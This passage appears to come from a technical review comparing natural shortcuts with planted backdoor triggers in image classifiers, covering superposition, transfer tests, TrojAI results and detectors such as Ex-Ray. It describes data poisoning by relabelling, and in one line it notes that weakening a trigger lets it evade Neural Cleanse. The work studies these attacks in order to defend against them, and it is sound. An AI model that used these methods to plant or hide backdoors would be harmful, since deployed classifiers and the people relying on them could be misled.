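Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack. They used small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect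 evidence. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to split a network's activity into separate features, worked better on attack-resistant networks, as expected if their features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether superposition makes such a classifier easier to attack, because nobody had a way to change its superposition directly.

They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. If an adversarial change works by slightly activating many real features that overlap with the target, a new network trained on such changes will learn something about those features. The 63.3 percent that Ilyas and his co-authors reported would then not show that the attack used a faint cue for the target class itself.

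Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack the account predicts. In a simple linear network with input weights W, the most effective small change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(v_k − v_j).

In the artificial tasks, an ordinary attack found changes that pointed almost exactly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension for each class, and so no need for overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Because the formula does not contain the image x, interference in a linear network leads directly to a universal perturbation for each pair of classes, although real networks are only approximately linear.

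The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small squares, and forced the information through a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two numbers for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. Without a narrow layer, it rose again when they used a training penalty that pushes a network towards simpler representations. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the cause in every vulnerable network.

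They tested whether attacks transfer between networks with seven classes and two dimensions, trained on three kinds of artificial data. When the features occurred independently of each other, each network arranged them differently, and an attack on one network worked on another 5 percent of the time. When features occurred in pairs, 33 percent of attacks transferred. When a regular pattern linked all the classes, the networks arranged the features almost identically, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. So a weakness can depend on crowding inside the network and still be shared by networks trained on the same data. A patch that works on many networks therefore doesn't have to show a cue for its target class.

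### Attacks that only one copy of a network falls for

Crawford and colleagues looked for attacks that depend on the chance peculiarities of one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from different random starting weights. They measured how far an adversarial change moved the copies' average answer, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between their answers to clean images of the two classes concerned. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network changed its answer, and they call such an attack an adversarial bug.

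Bugs were common among weak attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6 percent of successful attacks scored below 0.10. At 8 steps, only 0.2 percent did. The researchers also used Nakkiran's method to make changes designed not to fool the copies, then repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new network's accuracy fell to 11.3 percent with random targets and 7.8 percent with a fixed rule, so it had learned essentially nothing about the real classes. These changes were also fragile. After small random rotations, crops and colour shifts, the attacked network returned to the original class in 85.7 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for ordinary attacks.

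Universal perturbations show one of the two signs of a bug, poor transfer, but not the other, since they survive shifts fairly well. A universal patch is unlikely to be a fragile bug, because it has to work on thousands of different photographs. But the copies in this test all had the same design and training data, so a high score shows that a weakness returns whenever someone trains that design on that data, not whether the design or the data is responsible.

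### Triggers tested on other models

Tao and colleagues tested both patches and triggers that change an image's style. They conclude that the triggers they found in clean models come mainly from the dataset, and to a lesser extent from the network's design and training.

In their first test, they searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs at once, then tried them on five others. Most triggers succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on the new networks. The weakest, a style trigger meant to work on all classes, still succeeded on about half of the images for three of the networks. These rates are far higher than the near-zero figures for sea lions, but the conditions were easier. CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of 1,000, and the pixels in a patch can be changed by any amount. The triggers limited to one victim class made networks classify dogs as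 cats, which are among the easiest classes to confuse. Searching on three networks at once also selects triggers that the networks share. The test therefore shows that shared triggers exist, but not that a trigger found on a single network usually works on others.

A second test used three single networks, each trained on a random 80 percent of the data. Patches found on one network succeeded on the others between 80.9 and 96.3 percent of the time, compared with between 91.8 and 95.2 percent on their own networks. All the patches were mostly blue, which suggests that the networks had learned something about colour. However, any two of the training sets shared about four-fifths of their images. Training sets with no images in common would have shown whether the patches depend on particular photographs or on patterns that run through the whole collection.

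Network design made more difference. Most triggers found on two networks from one family worked better within that family than outside it, but the patch that made networks classify dogs as cats worked almost everywhere. The clearest contrast was between a vision transformer and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. A dog-to-cat patch found on the transformer succeeded 80.40 percent of the time there and 72.40 percent on ResNet-50, but patches found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's patch showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 patch looked like random pixels.

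This comparison suggests that each account is right about some patches. The transformer's patch behaves like a cue from the data that either architecture can learn, while the ResNet-50 patch seems to exploit a property of convolutional networks. However, the reported figures cover only one pair of classes, and a transformer trained on such a small dataset may not be typical.

Changing the training settings had less effect. Tao and colleagues retrained one network from scratch several times, changing one setting each time, and tested the triggers from their first test on each new version. Smaller batches (the groups of images a network processes before each weight update) lowered the success rates by about 20 percent. A different optimizer weakened the patch meant for all classes. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights had little effect. Most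 triggers still worked at least half the time, so they don't depend on one particular training run.

All these tests changed the network and kept the dataset the same or nearly the same. They show that the triggers survive many changes to the network. The claim about the dataset implies that the triggers would disappear with different data, which these tests cannot show.

### What happens when training includes attacks

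If patches exploit non-robust features, adversarial training should weaken them. This method trains a network on images altered, within a set limit, to cause as much error as possible. Tao and colleagues tested downloaded ImageNet networks that had been trained against changes of different sizes. Patches still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on networks trained against small changes. They failed only on the network trained against the largest changes, where a patch had to be well over the size limit to work. That network classified only 56.13 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 75.80 percent for a normally trained one.

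Style triggers did not weaken steadily. Their success rate was 20 percent at a training strength of 1.0 and 60 percent at 3.0.

These results do not favour either account. Ilyas and his co-authors would expect adversarial training to make a network ignore non-robust features, and Gorton and Lewis would expect it to reduce interference. Both would also expect some patches to still work, since the training guards against small changes spread over the image and a patch makes large changes in one place. Training a CIFAR-10 network on the patches themselves reduced accuracy far less than adversarial training did, by about 2 points, and cut the patches' success rate from 94.99 to 26.93 percent. The images of real objects stayed the same, so the data alone cannot determine which patches work.

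Adversarial training can also make ordinary shortcuts worse. In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained why with a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X using weights θ. When an attacker can change the features by a total of ε, the model's expected loss becomes

E[ ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖ )² ],

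so the attacker does less damage if the weights are small, by a measure that depends on how the attacker's budget works. Suppose that an animal's shape and its background carry the same information. A model can put a weight of 1 on the shape, or a weight of one half on each. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, what counts is the length of θ, which is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. Relying on the background as well reduces the damage by nearly a third. If the budget limits each feature separately, what counts is the sum of the weights, which is 1 either way. The background then helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the shape, so that the same change disturbs it less.

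Tests on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks mostly supported this. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet-9, an existing set of test images in which objects were pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Random backgrounds lowered a normal ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7 percent relative to matching ones. The drop was 18.9 percent for a ResNet-50 trained against changes of length up to 5.0, the setting at which Tao's patches failed. Nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the length of the change relied on backgrounds more than normal networks did, but only five of the ten trained with a limit on each pixel did.

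They also gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the better the network withstood attacks, as long as the test images had the same tints. They present this as evidence against attributing adversarial weakness to spurious cues in general. The result counts less against Ilyas and his co-authors than it may seem to, because a tint or a background can be a robust feature in their sense, one that small pixel changes do not destroy. The practical difficulty for developers is that a network that has become harder to fool with a sticker may also have become easier to mislead with a background, such as a beach.

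### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would vary the data as well as the network. Researchers could take two collections of photographs of the same ten classes from different sources, divide each into halves with no images in common, and train several convolutional networks and several transformers on each half. They would then search for patches of a fixed size on one network at a time, without selecting for patches that transfer, and try every patch on every other network. The explanations lead to different expectations:

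| The patch is tried on a network with | If it shows a cue from the data | If it depends on the design | If it is an accident of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same data and design, but new starting weights | Works | Works | Fails |
| The other half of the same collection | Works | Works | Fails |
| The same data but another design | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The same design but the other collection | Fails, unless both collections contain the cue | Works | Fails |

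This would still not separate a cue for the target class from interference, because the data can lead different networks to the same overlaps. To separate them, researchers would have to change a suspected cue in the training data. For the blue patches, they could recolour the training images so that blue is equally common in every class, retrain, and test the old patches again. They would also have to search for new patches and compare the smallest size that works before and after the change, since a search nearly always finds some patch. A control group of networks would train on images recoloured just as heavily but with the link between blue and the target class left intact.

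Recolouring the images might also rearrange the features inside the network, so a second experiment would use the original images and widen the layer in which the classes overlap. If the blue patches stop working after the recolouring but still work in the wider network, they contain a cue that the network learned from the data. If they still work after the recolouring but fail in the wider network, interference is the better explanation.

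## Can a shortcut learned from clean data serve as a trigger?

Recolouring photographs would test whether a known patch depends on a cue in the data. Researchers can also start with the data, look for cues that predict a label, and test how the model responds when those cues appear in other photographs. Most shortcuts change a model's accuracy by a few points, whereas a trigger has to make the model give one particular answer to most inputs. Few cues learned from clean data have been shown to do that.

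### Patterns computed from the dataset alone

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly associated with particular labels. They used statistical controls to discard associations that could be due to chance, then tested whether the remaining patterns changed models' predictions.

Mandal and colleagues investigated whether they could derive a targeted pattern from the dataset's statistics, without optimizing it against a network as universal patches normally require. A simple example would be the average "cow" photograph minus the average of all photographs. Adding a little of this pattern to a dog photograph might make the lower half greener, and so more like a typical picture of a cow.

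Controls for chance matter in a search this large. Testing 100 candidate patterns against 1,000 labels means checking 100,000 pairs. If the test wrongly accepts 1 percent of unrelated pairs, about 1,000 will look like real links.

The patterns that passed changed predictions in a more targeted way than generic corruptions such as noise, and their effects carried over to networks of different designs. Mandal and colleagues conclude that some weaknesses come from the dataset and not from the peculiarities of one model. Their evidence is more direct than the transfer of an optimized patch, because they did not tune the patterns to any network's responses.

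They call the patterns "backdoor-like", which is a stronger claim than saying that the patterns transfer. They report that the patterns alter predictions "directly and predictably", but a predictable effect can be weak. If a pattern raised the probability of "cow" from 1 to 10 percent on every photograph of a dog, its effect would be targeted and reliable, but the model would still classify every photograph as a dog.

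### A watermark that suggests cartons

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) measured one ImageNet shortcut in detail in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They noticed that many training photographs labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48 percent of them correctly, compared with 76 percent for all classes.

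To test the cue, the researchers wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in semi-transparent white, across every validation photograph. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, but its accuracy on the 50 photographs of cartons rose by 40 points, or 20 more correct answers.

The model switched to "carton" on far fewer than half of the photographs, although a loss of 26.7 points might suggest a trigger. Its average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07 to 7.63 percent, so at most about 15 percent of the photographs can have a "carton" probability of one half or more. The share of "carton" answers could be a little higher, because a model sometimes chooses a class with a probability below one half.

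Some of the loss probably comes from writing over the picture. Li and colleagues tried other texts on ResNet-50, and their results help to separate the two effects:

| Text across the photograph | Change in accuracy, all classes (points) | Change in accuracy, cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, in Chinese | −26.64 | +40 |
| "One two three four five six", in Chinese | −6.12 | +22 |
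| "Shortcut" twice, in Korean | −12.30 | +34 |
| "Shortcut", in Japanese | −2.66 | +18 |
| "Shortcut", in English | −6.39 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.54 | +4 |
| "Shortcut", in Arabic | −7.79 | +4 |

The English and Arabic texts hardly suggest cartons, yet they lower accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Li and colleagues infer that the presence of a watermark matters, rather than its content. Their figures fit this poorly, since one six-character Chinese text lowers accuracy more than four times as much as another. They suggest that characters with complex shapes look more like the original watermarks, and they chose the most damaging text for their benchmark. An attacker would choose it too, so its 26.7-point drop is a fair measure of how much the cue can harm this network, though not of how much an ordinary watermark does.

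The watermark's effect also depends heavily on what else is in the picture. It raised the "carton" probability by 42.46 points on photographs of cartons but by only 7.56 points on average over all classes. It mostly changes the prediction when a box is already visible, whereas a planted red square would work equally well whatever the picture showed.

The watermark affected other models less. Across the 19 models in the main comparison, average accuracy fell by 10.7 points and the "carton" probability rose by 1.74 points. Several were CLIP models. LAION, one of the web collections used to train them, also contains images of cartons with watermarks. The watermark is a measurable shortcut for these models, improving their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight photographs. But it is practically useless as a trigger, because it raised the "carton" probability over all photographs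 by at most 0.03 points.

Li and colleagues also weakened the cue by breaking its link with the label. They retrained ResNet-50's last layer on photographs of all classes with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters written over them. The loss caused by the test watermark fell from 25.40 to 5.78 points.

### Two weak cues together

A cue too weak to change a network's answer on its own may change it when combined with another cue. Li and colleagues built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which they could control the combination of cues. Each picture shows a car in the middle against a background, with another object on the right. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, which were all labeled correctly, 95 percent of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95 percent had an urban object, such as a fire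 hydrant, beside them. Country cars mostly appeared on forest or field roads with farm animals.

An ordinary network got 97.6 percent of test pictures right when they followed the same pattern. It got 17.7 percent wrong with only the background switched, 13.6 percent with only the object switched, and 71.6 percent with both switched. There are only two classes, so all of these mistakes went to the same answer.

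Simple addition can explain the jump. Suppose the car contributes 3 points of evidence for the right class, and the background and the object contribute 2 each. If either the background or the object counts against the right class instead, the total is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, and the network is still right. If both do, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the network changes its answer. An attacker who knew only the separate effect of each cue would underestimate their combined effect.

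UrbanCars shows that clean labels can produce such a combined trigger, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers made both correlations very strong, so only about 20 of the 8,000 training pictures had a car with both the wrong background and the wrong object. Few real datasets are likely to contain two correlations this strong.

Trying to remove one shortcut can also strengthen another. Li and colleagues discarded training pictures until hydrants and farm animals appeared equally often with both types of car, but they didn't balance the backgrounds. The new network no longer relied on these objects, but switching the background alone now made it misclassify 67.1 percent of cars, up from about 18 percent. Part of the rise may be due to the smaller training set, which had only about 800 pictures after balancing. Reweighting the pictures instead of discarding any had a smaller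 effect in the same direction, with the accuracy loss from an unusual background growing from 15.4 to 31.4 points.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* is named after this effect, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the effect puzzling and notes that real data contain several shortcuts, but any set of corrective edits covers only some of them. A developer who tests for a trigger before such a repair therefore has to test again afterwards.

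### Features that are enough by themselves

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues like the watermark. They call a spurious feature "harmful" if it alone can make a classifier output a class when the picture contains no object of that class. For example, 15 percent of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one. As a result, classifiers label some photographs of feeders "hummingbird" although they show no bird.

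The search uses the last step of the network's calculation. The score for class k is a weighted sum of the activities φⱼ of 2,048 neurons,

f_k(x) = Σ w_kj φⱼ(x) + b_k.

Neuhaus and colleagues took the 2,048 products for every training photograph of the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the photographs differ from one another. The score then becomes

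f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + a constant,

where α_l(x) is what component l adds to the score. One of the components for hummingbirds rises when a feeder is in view.

To see what each component responds to, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise α_l. They used an adversarially trained network because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to that class. One researcher inspected the results for all classes in about 13 hours and marked the components whose images showed something other than the class object. A second person then checked the marked components, which left 322 features in 230 classes.

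So almost a quarter of the classes had at least one, though the count depends on the criteria. An earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it did not require a feature to be enough by itself.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed a feature without the object. They ranked nine million images from another collection, Open Images, by how strongly each activated the component, and kept only those that at least two of four networks assigned to the class. They gathered 75 for each of 100 features. These photographs show that the mistake happens, but not how often, because the researchers chose them for being misclassified.

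They scored each model on this collection by how often it gave the class a higher probability for a random photograph of the real object than for a random photograph with only the feature. A model that ignored the feature should score close to 1. The adversarially trained network used in the search averaged 0.63, and ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, averaged 0.80. The first network scored only 0.28 on flagpoles, so it usually gave the flagpole class a higher probability for an American flag without a pole than for a real flagpole.

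The closest thing to an attack success rate comes from a small test in an appendix to *Spurious Features Everywhere*. The researchers collected ten photographs of bird feeders, ten of buildings or canals and ten of American flags, this time without using any model to choose them. The adversarially trained network labelled six of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", eight of the building or canal photographs "gondola" and seven of the flag photographs "flagpole", though none showed the object named.

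These rates are high enough for a trigger, but ten photographs give only a rough estimate. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The test is also easier than a trigger's task, which is to change the classifier's answer when the picture contains an object that has its own label. When a picture shows only a feeder, a classifier with 1,000 labels must still choose one of them, and "hummingbird" may be the closest available.

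On the four feeder photographs that the network did not label "hummingbird", it answered "bee", "lycaenid" (a kind of butterfly), "pop bottle" and "fox squirrel", and gave "hummingbird" a probability of at most 2 percent. If those labels describe what was in the pictures, the feeder failed to produce the label "hummingbird" whenever a competing object was present. But Neuhaus and colleagues also found photographs of bees on feeders that four networks labelled "hummingbird", so a competing object does not always prevent the error. Similarly, jets of water led networks to label many fountains "fireboat".

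Results from models with more labels support the idea that a missing label is part of the problem. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A vision transformer trained on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850 on the test collection, and the same design trained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.931. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes, the second model still scored 0.917, though flagpoles remained difficult.

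Neuhaus and colleagues also stopped spurious components from raising the score, while still letting them lower it. On the small test, "flagpole" answers fell from seven to none, "hummingbird" answers from six to three, and "gondola" answers from eight to four. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the components caused many of the wrong answers. Half of the "gondola" mistakes remained, so either other components also respond to canals or "gondola" was the best remaining label.

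In another appendix they used an image generator to edit photographs, and changed the predicted class by adding only spurious features of the target class. This comes closer to an attack, since the edit has to overcome whatever the photograph already shows. But the tool makes a separate edit for each photograph. A trigger in the sense used so far would be a single feeder that works when pasted into most photographs.

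### Triggers made by relabelling

Wenger and colleagues wrote a tool to pick out objects for relabelling attacks. It builds a network of objects, linking any two that appear in the same photographs, and then looks for well-connected objects, which appear with many different classes. These include jeans, doormats and plastic bags in ImageNet, and wheels, glasses and houseplants in Open Images.

Objects that appear with many classes are poor candidates for a natural shortcut. If a pencil appears with tables, chairs and desks, its presence is weak evidence of which one is the label. A feeder is a strong cue because it appears almost only with hummingbirds. An object that appears with many classes is more useful to an attacker who intends to relabel photographs, because the attacker can use it to poison examples from several classes.

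The relabelling can even reverse a natural cue. If pencils appear mostly on tables, a clean model may learn that a pencil is weak evidence for "table", while a model trained on the attacker's false "chair" labels learns that it is evidence for "chair".

According to *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the published version of the paper, models trained this way behave like models trained on datasets that researchers assembled for the purpose. This makes the method useful for research, because photographing thousands of people or things with a chosen object takes a lot of work. The comparison does not show how strong the same objects would be as cues without the false labels.

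Wenger and colleagues write that physical triggers resist all the defences designed for digital patterns. Trigger inversion, for instance, would have difficulty with a pencil whose size, angle and position vary between photographs. A natural trigger such as a feeder would cause the same difficulty. A person checking the training labels would be more likely to catch the planted trigger, because "chair" is visibly wrong for a picture of a pencil on a table. They would find nothing wrong with the label "hummingbird" on a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder.

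### Soccer fields and eight in the morning

The soccer field that TrojAI's evaluators imagined beside a military base is a natural cue that someone could exploit on purpose. Comparing bases that have a field with bases that don't isn't enough to show how well it would work. Suppose a classifier mistakes 40 of 50 bases with a field for schools, and only 5 of 50 without one. The difference is 70 percentage points, but bases with soccer fields may also have more housing or lie closer to towns, and the classifier may be responding to those features.

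The average causal effect separates these explanations. Let Y be 1 if the classifier answers "school" and 0 otherwise. Then

ACE = E[Y | do(field)] − E[Y | do(no field)],

where "do" means that someone adds or removes the field and leaves the rest of the scene alone. If editing a field into the 50 photographs without one raises the number of "school" answers from 5 to 15, the effect on those bases is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An army that built a field on one of them would still fail to fool the classifier 70 percent of the time.

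Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of such an effect. A z-score divides the measured effect by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of photographs grows. If the error rate is 20 percent on 50,000 photographs and 21 percent on another 50,000, the z-score is about 3.9, well above the usual threshold of about 2. The difference is almost certainly real, but an attacker would gain only one extra mistake per hundred attempts. Mandal and colleagues' controls for chance likewise establish that a pattern is linked to a label, but not how strongly a model responds to it.

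Time of day is a harder case. Suppose that a classifier of aerial photographs misclassifies 15 percent of those taken at eight in the morning and 10 percent of the rest. Under the broad definition that TrojAI's evaluators used, this could count as a natural vulnerability. An attacker can't add the hour itself to a photograph, but could imitate the long shadows or low light that the classifier presumably responds to. An army could also move its equipment at eight, when the classifier is more likely to make a mistake.

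That army would gain little. The classifier would still be right 85 percent of the time, and the army couldn't choose the wrong answer it gave. Developers would find it useful to know that the model performs worse at that hour, but the hour isn't a trigger for an attacker who wants a particular answer. If further study showed that one kind of shadow made the classifier label most bases as schools, the shadow would be the trigger, and the hour would only be a clue to it.

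### From weak cue to trigger

The results can be roughly compared as attack success rates. The first row gives an upper limit on confident answers, because the available figure is an average probability. The last row repeats the result for the optimized patch that Tao and colleagues found for a clean network.

| Cue | What the photographs showed | Share assigned to the cue's class |
|---|---|---|
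| Chinese watermark, ResNet-50 | Any ImageNet class | At most 15% with a probability of one half or more |
| Switched background, UrbanCars | A car of the other type | 17.7% |
| Switched background, after balancing the objects | A car of the other type | 67.1% |
| Switched background and object | A car of the other type | 71.6% |
| Bird feeder, canal scene or flag | No object of the cue's class | 6, 8 and 7 out of 10 |
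| Optimized patch, VGG16 | Any ImageNet class | 93.82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a network that guessed at random would produce the target half the time with two classes and almost never with 1,000. The table omits the tennis ball of Khaddaj and colleagues because they did not report how often it worked. Still, none of the cues that arose naturally has a measured success rate near that of the patch on photographs of other classes.

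A fair comparison would begin by adding each cue to the same random photographs from other classes, with no model involved in choosing them. The useful number is

P[F(x + s) = t] − P[F(x + c) = t],

where s is the cue, t is the class it suggests, and c is a control of the same size and position. For the watermark, c could be English text with the same font size and transparency. For the feeder it could be a lantern. The subtraction removes answers that the photograph would have received anyway, along with mistakes that come from covering part of it. People would have to label the altered photographs too, since a cue that changes their answer as well isn't a hidden trigger.

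The test should give a result for each victim class, because a single average per cue would hide that the watermark has a strong effect on boxes and a weak effect elsewhere. It should also vary the size of the cue. A feeder that works on 60 percent of photographs when it fills half the picture is less useful to an attacker than one that works as often when it fills only a corner. Researchers would also have to test the strongest cues for each class in pairs, because two weak cues together can do what neither does alone.

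The retraining test proposed for the blue patches would also show why a network predicts "hummingbird" when it sees a feeder. If it still does so after training on data in which feeders are equally common in every class, the correlation between feeders and hummingbirds was not the only cause, and the next step would be to add a label for feeders.

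## Can a planted trigger be told apart from a natural one?

An attacker can keep training a model until the planted trigger works almost every time. Natural triggers might be weaker, because nobody trains a model to respond to them. If so, a defender could tell the two apart by their success rates. TrojAI's evaluators tested this on the traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11 of the programme.

### Patches on clean and poisoned models

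Each Round 11 image shows a traffic sign at a random position in front of a background scene. The planted triggers were either polygons on the sign or photo filters over the whole image. Reese and colleagues optimized new patches against both clean and poisoned models to make a model give signs from one randomly chosen class the same wrong label. They adapted the programme's image generator so that the patched images looked essentially like the models' training images.

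The patches came in three sizes for each of two positions. Those in the top right corner of the background measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels in 256-by-256 images. Those on the sign itself covered 50–75, 35–50 or 5–15 percent of its area. Only the small patches on the sign match the form of the planted polygons.

Large background patches had consistently high success rates, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20 percent of the time, while small patches on the sign did better on average. Clean and poisoned models gave broadly similar results, except that only poisoned models had a group of small and medium patches on the sign with unusually high success rates.

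The evaluators examined the small patches in that group that worked more than 80 percent of the time. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73 percent of these patches produced that trigger's target label, and most of them looked like the planted polygon, so the optimizer had found the attacker's backdoor. After the evaluators excluded every patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and poisoned models disappeared. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

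The evaluators also replaced the optimized patterns with an unfamiliar sign, random noise or plain black. Noise and black had no effect in the background. The unfamiliar sign and noise almost always worked less than 10 percent of the time when used as small patches on the sign, and black worked somewhat more often. Covering part of the sign therefore explains little of the optimized patches' effect.

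Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's scores. Their chapter is about whether natural triggers of the same form as the planted ones could have misled the detectors. The executive summary of the same report describes natural trojans as "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one". This is compatible with the chapter's conclusion because the summary is about what an adversary could exploit.

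Round 11 was an unfortunate choice even for that narrower point. At least half of the competing teams misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, so there were hardly any false positives that natural triggers could have caused.

### Why other researchers found stronger natural triggers

The 80 percent limit does not hold elsewhere. The small patch that Tao and colleagues found for a clean VGG16 works on about 94 percent of photographs. Their optimizer could vary the patch's shape and position, while the evaluators fixed the position and counted only small patches on the sign. In Round 11, background patches 32 pixels wide did only slightly worse than the large ones. They cover 1.6 percent of the image, compared with 0.9 percent for the VGG16 patch. So Round 11 also had strong natural triggers, but the evaluators excluded them from the comparison because no planted trigger had that form.

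Other differences probably contributed. Many Round 11 models were adversarially trained, at varying strengths, whereas Tao's main results are for normally trained models. The signs are synthetic, with bold shapes and symbols, and may give a network fewer faint textures to rely on than photographs do. Tao and his co-authors also tried several target classes per model and reported the best result, while the evaluators drew the victim class at random.

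For some kinds of trigger, strength does separate planted triggers from natural ones. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, searched CIFAR-10 models for slight warps of the image that would act as triggers. On a smoothed version of the attack success rate, the best warps scored 28.8 percent on average for clean models and at least 97.8 percent for models with a planted warp. Tao and colleagues also had little success with such warps on clean models. A near-perfect success rate is therefore good evidence that a warp was planted, but not that a patch was.

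A weak trigger also does not prove that a model is clean. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), an attacker can weaken a planted trigger until Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method of Wang and colleagues, no longer distinguishes the model from a clean one.

### Comparing the trigger with the target class

A defender can examine what a trigger contains instead of measuring how well it works. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) assume that a natural trigger consists of features that really distinguish the victim class from the target class. In one clean ImageNet network, a patch of 25 × 25 pixels caused 78 percent of hummingbird photographs to be classified as "junco", another bird. The patch showed what looked like a junco's eyes and beak, whereas a red square planted to trigger the label "cow" shows no features of a cow.

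Ex-Ray takes triggers that another detector has found and judges whether each is natural by comparing two sets of internal features. The other detector is usually ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to identify likely target classes and then optimizes a patch for each class.

Let g be the part of the network up to some late layer, and h the rest, so that the output is h(g(x)). For a photograph x_V of the victim class and a photograph x_T of the target class, the method looks for a mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature in that layer, such that

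h(M ⊙ g(x_T) + (1 − M) ⊙ g(x_V)) = T and

h(M ⊙ g(x_V) + (1 − M) ⊙ g(x_T)) = V.

Where M is 1, the two photographs exchange the feature, and where M is 0, each keeps its own. The exchange has to swap both labels. Otherwise the method could miss features whose absence matters, for instance when a trigger works by suppressing what makes a hummingbird look like a hummingbird. The procedure is then:

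1. Find the smallest mask M₁ that swaps the labels of ordinary victim and target photographs. An optimizer starts with every entry at 1 and shrinks the mask as far as it can.
2. Find the smallest mask M₂ that does the same for victim photographs with and without the trigger.
3. Measure how far the masks overlap. The trigger counts as natural if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂), where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.
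4. If the overlap is too small, test whether each mask can do the other's job. The trigger still counts as natural if both succeed more than 80 percent of the time in both directions.
5. Report a planted backdoor if at least one trigger fails these tests.

Suppose the layer has five features and M₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If a trigger gives M₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5 and the smaller mask also adds up to 1.5, so the overlap is complete. If the trigger instead gives M₂ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2 out of 2, or 10 percent, and the trigger looks planted.

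Liu and her or his colleagues' results on TrojAI's training sets show a large drop in false alarms, at some cost:

| Models and planted trigger | Poisoned models found, ABS alone | Poisoned models found, with Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Clean models flagged, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
| Round 2, filter | 94% | 74% | 53% | 6% |
| Round 3, polygon | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
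| Round 3, filter | 85% | 59% | 66% | 8% |
| Round 4, polygon | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |
| Round 4, filter | 92% | 67% | 75% | 9% |

The starting point makes the improvement look a little larger than it is, because Liu and colleagues deliberately let ABS search for large triggers, which produced many false alarms. But after they tuned the whole system on the training sets, it came first in Rounds 2 and 4 and second in Round 3 on models whose labels they could not see. Requiring the exchange to work in both directions mattered less than the general idea. It raised accuracy over the better of two one-way versions by 5 points for Round 2 polygons and by less than 2 points in the other five rows.

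Ex-Ray can mistake a natural trigger for a planted one, and the reverse. In one clean model, the victim and target signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance made the model confuse them. The trigger that ABS found didn't resemble the features that separate the signs, so Ex-Ray treated it as planted. In a poisoned model, the two signs differed mainly in border color, which was red on one and white on the other. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray treated it as natural.

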